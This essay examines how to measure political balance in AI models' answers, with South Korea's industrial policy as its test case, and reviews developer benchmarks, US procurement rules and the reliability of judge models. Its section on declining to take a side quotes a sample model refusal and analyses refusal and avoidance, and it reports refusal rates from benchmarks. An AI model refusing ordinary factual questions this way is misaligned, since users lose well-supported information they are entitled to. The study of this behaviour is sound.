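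In this table, "well supported" means good evidence backs the claim as worded and informed people on both sides could accept it. "Disputed" means credible evidence points both ways or is too thin to settle the matter. "Contradicted" means clear evidence goes against the claim. A small change in wording can move a claim from one group to another.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's heavy industry drive expanded the industries it targeted | Well supported | Their output rose by over 100% relative to other industries |
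| Consumers pay a substantial part of the cost of their own country's tariffs | Well supported | 95% of a panel of economists agreed |
| Protection without performance conditions usually fails to create competitive industries | Well supported | Wade and the World Bank agree on this, though mostly from case studies |
| Subsidies can win a large market share and still lose money | Well supported | Chinese shipbuilders gained 18 cents in profit per dollar of subsidy |
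| On average, countries have grown faster after opening to trade | Well supported | By about 1.5 points a year, but trade may not be the only cause |
| The heavy industry drive made South Korea richer | Disputed | One model gives a gain of 3% of GDP, but full opening might have done better |
| Industrial policy was the main cause of East Asia's growth | Disputed | Wade and Amsden give it a central role, but the measured gains are small |
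| Poor countries today can repeat Korea's success | Disputed | The World Bank is more hopeful than in 1993, but few have tried under similar conditions |
| The Washington Consensus reforms raised growth | Disputed | Reformers did better in one large comparison, but growth stalled in many countries after 1980 |
| Governments can never pick winners | Contradicted | Korea's targeted industries became successful exporters |
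| East Asia grew rich by leaving investment to the market | Contradicted | Half of Korea's domestic credit consisted of subsidised policy loans |
| The World Bank advises poor countries against industrial policy | Contradicted | This was broadly true in 1993, but the Bank changed its advice in 2026 |

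## What would count as balanced treatment, and who can judge it?

A balanced answer to a disputed question about development should follow the evidence where there is any, and treat competing values evenly where evidence can't settle the matter. Developers' own tests mostly address the simpler question of whether a model treats American liberals and conservatives alike. The US government's neutrality rules apply to every subject but leave the measuring to the companies that sell the models. Nobody seems to have published a test of balance for development economics.

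### Five standards for one question

Suppose a student asks a model, "Did industrial policy cause South Korea's growth?" A developer could choose among at least five standards for a balanced answer, and an answer that meets one often fails another.

The simplest standard is equal space, which this answer meets:

Supporters of industrial policy argue that cheap state loans and export targets built South Korea's steel, shipbuilding and electronics industries. Supporters of free markets argue that the country grew rich because the state left investment decisions to private firms.

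The answer gives each side exactly 20 words, but the claim in its second sentence is false, because subsidised policy loans made up half of the country's domestic credit during the heavy industry drive of the 1970s. The answer also leaves out the better free-market argument, about opening the capital market to every firm.

Due weight means giving each view space in proportion to the evidence and expert support behind it:

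> State intervention explains part of the country's growth, though economists disagree about how much. State loans in the 1970s more than doubled the output of the targeted industries relative to others. By one estimate, the loans made the country about 3 per cent richer, a small part of its total growth. Exports, schooling, high savings and land reform probably mattered too, and a freer capital market might have raised growth even more.

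A free-market economist could complain that the last argument gets only nine words, and Wade could complain that the answer never mentions the view that state direction was central to Korea's success.

Both views would have to appear in an answer that met the standard of Overton pluralism. The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues write *W*(*x*) for the set of all reasonable answers to a question *x*. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output equals *W*(*x*), either as a list or as one text that combines the answers:

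Some scholars think state direction was the main cause. Others credit openness to trade, low inflation and schooling. Some think industrial policy helped, but less than a freer capital market would have. Others emphasise land reform, American aid or low wages.

The student now knows what people believe but not which beliefs have good evidence, so the answer fails on due weight. Someone also has to decide what belongs in *W*(*x*). *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train even a small model to write such answers, but training can't determine which views are reasonable.

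*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other kinds of pluralism. A steerable model takes the perspective the context calls for, so it could answer as Wade would. A distributional model matches the opinions of a population. If 60 per cent of economists would answer yes to a question, 60 per cent of the model's answers would be yes. Such a model is useful for simulating a survey, but a student who asks once would get one side at random.

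Another standard is to treat mirrored requests alike. Suppose one student asks for the case that industrial policy made South Korea rich, and another asks for the case that the country grew rich in spite of it:

> The state lent cheaply to heavy industry, required firms to export, and built a steel industry that the World Bank had advised against.

> Korean firms prospered by selling abroad at world prices, while much of the state's cheap credit went to its less productive plants.

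The model has helped both students equally well, but each has read only one side. Two equally inaccurate paragraphs would also pass unless someone checked the facts.

Fisher and colleagues describe a related standard, uniform neutrality, under which a model answers a question the same way no matter who asks it. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested failed this standard badly, since adding one sentence about the asker's politics reversed most of their scores.

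Finally, a model can decline to take a side:

> Economists disagree about this, and it would not be appropriate for an AI to choose between them.

Refusing to answer withholds well-supported facts along with the disputed ones. Fisher and colleagues distinguish refusal from avoidance, in which the model gives related information without answering. For example, a model might say only that South Korea adopted its first five-year plan in 1962. Avoidance is more helpful than refusal but can still suggest an answer, because a student may conclude that the plan explains the country's growth. A model that refuses only when asked to defend one of the two sides is also biased, even though no single refusal expresses a position.

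### Separating facts from values

The student's question is really several questions, and different standards suit different parts of it.

| Part of the question | Kind | What a balanced answer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the drive expand the industries it targeted? | Factual, well supported | State that it did |
| Did it make the country richer? | Factual, disputed | Give the estimate and the reasons for doubt |
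| Does "cause" mean the main cause or one of several? | A matter of meaning | Make clear which sense it is using |
| Was the growth worth the low wages and the repression? | A value judgement | Explain the competing values without ranking them |

One way to tell facts from values is to ask whether two people would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. Suppose both accept that the drive raised GDP by 3 per cent. One approves of it, and the other objects that workers who could not vote or strike bore much of the burden. More data on steel output would not settle their disagreement. Chupilkin's conjoint experiment used the same idea by giving the models fixed projections, so that they only had to weigh the outcomes.

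The line is less clear when someone has to act on the evidence. How much proof a government should want before copying South Korea's policies depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how else it could use the money. A model can describe the evidence as moderately strong and leave open whether that is enough for Ethiopia to act on.

### When equal space misleads

Giving both views equal space suits the value judgement in the table and does little harm on a factual question where the evidence is about even. It becomes false balance when a model presents two views as equally supported although the evidence favours one. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism" and warn that it can mislead users about how credible a view is.

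In one panel of economists, 95 per cent accepted that consumers bear a substantial part of the cost of their own country's tariffs. Even if the other 5 per cent all rejected this claim, an answer with one paragraph for each side would give them ten times their share of the space. But length matters less than whether the reader learns how much support each view has. A long account of a minority view does no harm if it says plainly that few economists hold that view, while two short sentences in the form "some say this, others say that" can mislead.

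In their own small test, Fisher and colleagues found many two-sided answers to questions that they thought needed a direct one. They turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which bans slavery and torture, into 48 opinion questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of its answers, while GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 per cent of the time. All the models in the main test are now old, and GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 answers from each set of questions, with 75 per cent agreement.

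Due weight has a weakness too, because expert opinion changes. In 1993, an answer that weighted views by expert support would have relied heavily on the World Bank's advice against promoting particular industries, which the Bank has since dropped. An answer that described the studies and mentioned how few there were would have stayed accurate longer than one that reported the consensus. The choice of experts also matters, since a panel of professors at American universities is a poor source for how much support Amsden's account of Korea has among Korean economists.

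### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral. Some parts of their argument apply more strongly to the Korean question than others.

Some argue that no point between left and right is neutral, since a moderate view is also a political position. For example, committed people on both sides would reject the claim that industrial policy helped Korea "somewhat". Staying silent isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever is already stronger. If a lender is pressing a government to cut its tariffs, a model that won't discuss Korea's tariffs leaves the lender's advice unchallenged.

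They add that nobody can verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Neutrality is also technically difficult. Models learn from biased text and from people with opinions, and their answers vary randomly, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality, which the philosopher Joseph Raz wrote "can be a matter of degree". They also discuss a reply from political philosophy, that neutrality of justification may be possible. On this view, a rule is neutral if its defence doesn't depend on one idea of the good life being better than another. The rule "Say how strong the evidence is" comes close, since a Korean planner and a free-market economist could both accept it before seeing the evidence. Fisher and colleagues note that even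 this form of neutrality rests on some values, such as tolerance.

The argument about the midpoint is strongest for value judgements. On a factual question, a model should report what the studies found, even if that favours one side. It shouldn't answer "half" just because one side credits industrial policy with all of Korea's growth and the other with none. The argument about hidden intentions is a problem for rules that forbid deliberate bias, but not for tests that only compare what models write. Researchers can also measure the randomness in a model's answers by asking the same question many times.

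Another objection to neutrality is that people may not want it. They tend to prefer models that agree with them, and an answer that covers every viewpoint can be tiring to read. Fisher and colleagues also point out that some political viewpoints can be better informed than others, so a developer insisting on neutrality might have to include worse information. This problem of false balance is the best reason not to treat neutrality as the goal on factual questions.

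Some of the eight approximations contradict one another. Uniform neutrality gives an admirer and a critic of Park Chung Hee the same answer, while "reflective neutrality" gives each user an answer that mirrors their own bias. Neutrality through diversity relies on users having many differently biased models to choose from, but in IssueBench, ten models from several developers wrote similar texts on nearly every issue.

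The most practical suggestion is for developers to publish a "political nutrition label" listing a model's measured biases on several dimensions, with separate labels for different countries and languages. For development, these labels could show that a model writes more favourably about China's push for technological self-reliance in Chinese than in English, a difference that an average score would hide.

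### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tests for equal treatment of mirrored requests. Its method, published as Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, written from opposing political perspectives. The prompts cover nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about what research supports a claim. A Claude model then grades each pair on three measures:

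- even-handedness: whether both answers are similarly helpful, deep and well supported
- opposing perspectives: whether the answers acknowledge the other side
- refusals: whether the model declines to help

In November 2025, the scores for even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because the two Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic notes that such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

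Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. The number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to 23 of the 1,350, and refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. With so few failures left, the test can hardly distinguish between good models.

A model can be even-handed without writing balanced answers. Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent on even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46 per cent of its responses. Omitting those views is reasonable when a user asks for a one-sided essay, but it means that a high score is weak evidence that any one student would read a balanced answer about Korea.

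The measure can also conflict with due weight. Suppose a model answers two mirrored prompts, one for research showing that consumers pay for tariffs and one for research showing that foreign exporters pay for all of them. The evidence for the first claim is much better, so an accurate model would give a stronger answer to the first prompt. The grader might mark the pair as uneven, because it checks for similar strength of evidence whether or not there is a consensus. Anthropic's own guidelines avoid this conflict. Under them, Claude should be accurate, and should represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

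Anthropic states that it focused on current American politics and did not assess international contexts. The test would be easy to extend to development. A researcher could ask a model what research supports the claim that industrial policy made South Korea rich, and then what research supports the claim that South Korea grew rich despite it. It would be fairer to expect symmetrical answers on this question than on tariffs, because credible evidence exists on both sides.

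### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks for faults in single answers instead of comparing pairs. It lists five:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint on political grounds
- amplifying the political slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one
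- refusing a political question without good reason

The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A charged question on Korea might be "Why do free-market economists keep lying about how Korea got rich?" A model that joined in the accusation would show the second fault. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1.

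OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the larger effect. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of the company's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity, scored above zero. That fits the argument that neutrality is a matter of degree, though it could also mean the grader is too strict.

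OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, for example, a bias rate of up to 10 per cent among those would be consistent with the estimate.

Checking for one-sided coverage comes closest to testing for due weight, but the result depends on which views the grader considers legitimate. A grader that counted "the Korean state left investment to private firms" as a legitimate view would penalise the due-weight answer above for leaving it out.

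The topics come from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles. AINews reports that "Economy & Work" makes up 12.9 per cent of them. Some of these may touch on trade, but from American voters' viewpoint. OpenAI began with American English and says early results suggest the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. It left web search out of the test, so the results don't cover answers that draw on web sources.

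### US rules for models the government buys

In July 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order on political bias in the language models that federal agencies buy. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House budget office memo dated 11 December, tells agencies how to carry out the order. Models must follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", they must be truthful and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the models' output unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

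Both principles cover all subjects, so they apply when a Treasury official asks a purchased model about South Korea. The truth-seeking principle comes closer to due weight than anything else in these official definitions. It would count against the answer with 20 words for each side, because half of that answer is untrue.

The neutrality principle sets different standards for developers and models. Its rule for developers covers only what they do intentionally, so a developer whose model favours a government's policies because the training text did would not break it. The model could still fall short of the broader requirement to be neutral and nonpartisan, but the principle doesn't define those words. The order also reflects its domestic origins, since its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, with no mention of economic policy.

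Agencies have been turning the memo into contract terms during 2026. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, followed with a contract clause for AI. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the August draft, and that its "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points. The agency issued the clause around the start of October, and it took effect on the 19th, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The Pentagon had its own guidance four days later, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

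Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must measure and disclose their models' political bias. Hickok (2026) objects that the OMB memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and hardly examines existing contracts. A vendor could presumably submit results from tests like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which mostly cover American political topics such as abortion and immigration. The official asking about South Korea would then be relying on a test of how the model discusses those topics.

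### Asking users from both parties

Another approach is to let readers decide. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, yielding 180,126 assessments. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), reports that people, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning significantly left. Stanford GSB reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, users thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that users rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

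The most convincing result is that Democrats and Republicans agreed. If people simply saw bias in whatever they disliked, Democrats should have found the answers neutral or too conservative. Anthropic's test, which used a different method and newer models, also ranked Gemini first and GPT-5 near the bottom.

All the respondents were American, however, and they may share an idea of where the political centre lies. In South Korea, where right-wing governments directed investment for decades, people might not see praise for state planning as left-wing. Most of the topics also involve conflicting values, and public perception is a sensible way to judge slant on those because there is no correct answer for readers to miss. The effects of Korea's steel subsidies are a factual question, and a reader who sees slant in an answer about them could just as easily be wrong about the facts.

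Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to take a neutral stance. The models then wrote more ambivalent answers, users saw the answers as more neutral, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. That is a good result on abortion, but a model trained to maximise such ratings on every subject might learn to sound ambivalent even about factual questions, such as who pays for tariffs.

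Hall warns in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that without better tools for measuring bias, technology executives are left to decide which way their models lean. Users' ratings are one alternative, with the advantage that no company controls them.

### Experts

Economists are well placed to check the factual part of an answer. If it said that the Korean state left investment to private firms, they would notice the error, while most users would not. But experts also have views, and some of the leading ones on Korea have spent their careers on one side of the debate over state-led and market-led development.

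A developer could choose experts from both sides and ask each only whether the answer describes their own view in a way they would accept. The economist Bryan Caplan called a similar exercise the "ideological Turing test", and Anthropic says that Claude should be able to pass it. Wade would judge the sentences on state direction, and an economist from the Cato Institute would judge those on free markets. They would not have to be impartial or agree with each other about Korea. A third group, perhaps economic historians with no published position on the question, would still have to decide whether the answer weighs the two views correctly.

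The drawback is cost. Two experts could grade a few hundred answers, but a study such as Lim and Röttger's produces 12,000 per model.

### What agreement between judge models shows

Judge models can grade at that scale, so both Anthropic and OpenAI use them. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. The grader agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92 per cent of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94 per cent of the time. In a similar exercise, people agreed with one another only 85 per cent of the time.

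These percentages overstate the graders' reliability, because most pairs pass and graders would often agree by chance. The six models' even-handedness scores averaged about 90 per cent. Two graders that each passed 90 per cent of the pairs at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 92 per cent is therefore only a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If the human graders passed a similar share, their 85 per cent agreement was hardly better than chance.

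Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave the models. For even-handedness, the correlation between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders was 0.86, and between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 it was above 0.99. With only six models, one outlier can produce correlations this high. If a second grader reversed the order of the top four models but kept GPT-5's score at 89 and Llama 4's at 66, the correlation with the original scores would still be 0.99.

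The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders used the same instructions but applied different standards of even-handedness, which only a person reading the answers could discover.

High agreement also can't rule out a bias that the graders share. Suppose each grader's score is the sum of the answer's true balance, a bias that both graders have, and a random error of the grader's own. Let these vary independently across answers, with variances of 1, 2 and 0.5. The correlation between the graders is then

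(1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.86

but the correlation between either grader and the true balance is only 1/√3.5, or 0.53. These variances are invented, but they show that two graders could agree as well as Claude and GPT-5 did while both graded poorly.

There is some evidence that models share a bias. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles by political slant. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognised 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. If judge models have the same bias on economic topics, they could all label a neutral account of Korean planning as left-leaning.

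Claude and GPT-5 are both American-built, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a Chinese-built judge would rate the same text. Agreement between GPT-5 and DeepSeek on a text about Chinese subsidies would be stronger evidence that the rating is fair, since any national bias should push their ratings in opposite directions. Even then, the two might share a bias from their training data, such as the same version of Korean history learned from the same English textbooks.

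The most direct way to check graders is to give them answers with known faults. The answer with 20 words for each side is a good candidate. Researchers could add a second that omits the performance conditions attached to Korean loans, and a third that replaces South Korea with an invented country. If a grader rates the first answer as balanced, it is measuring how much space each side gets rather than accuracy, and the researchers would learn this before using that grader on 12,000 texts.
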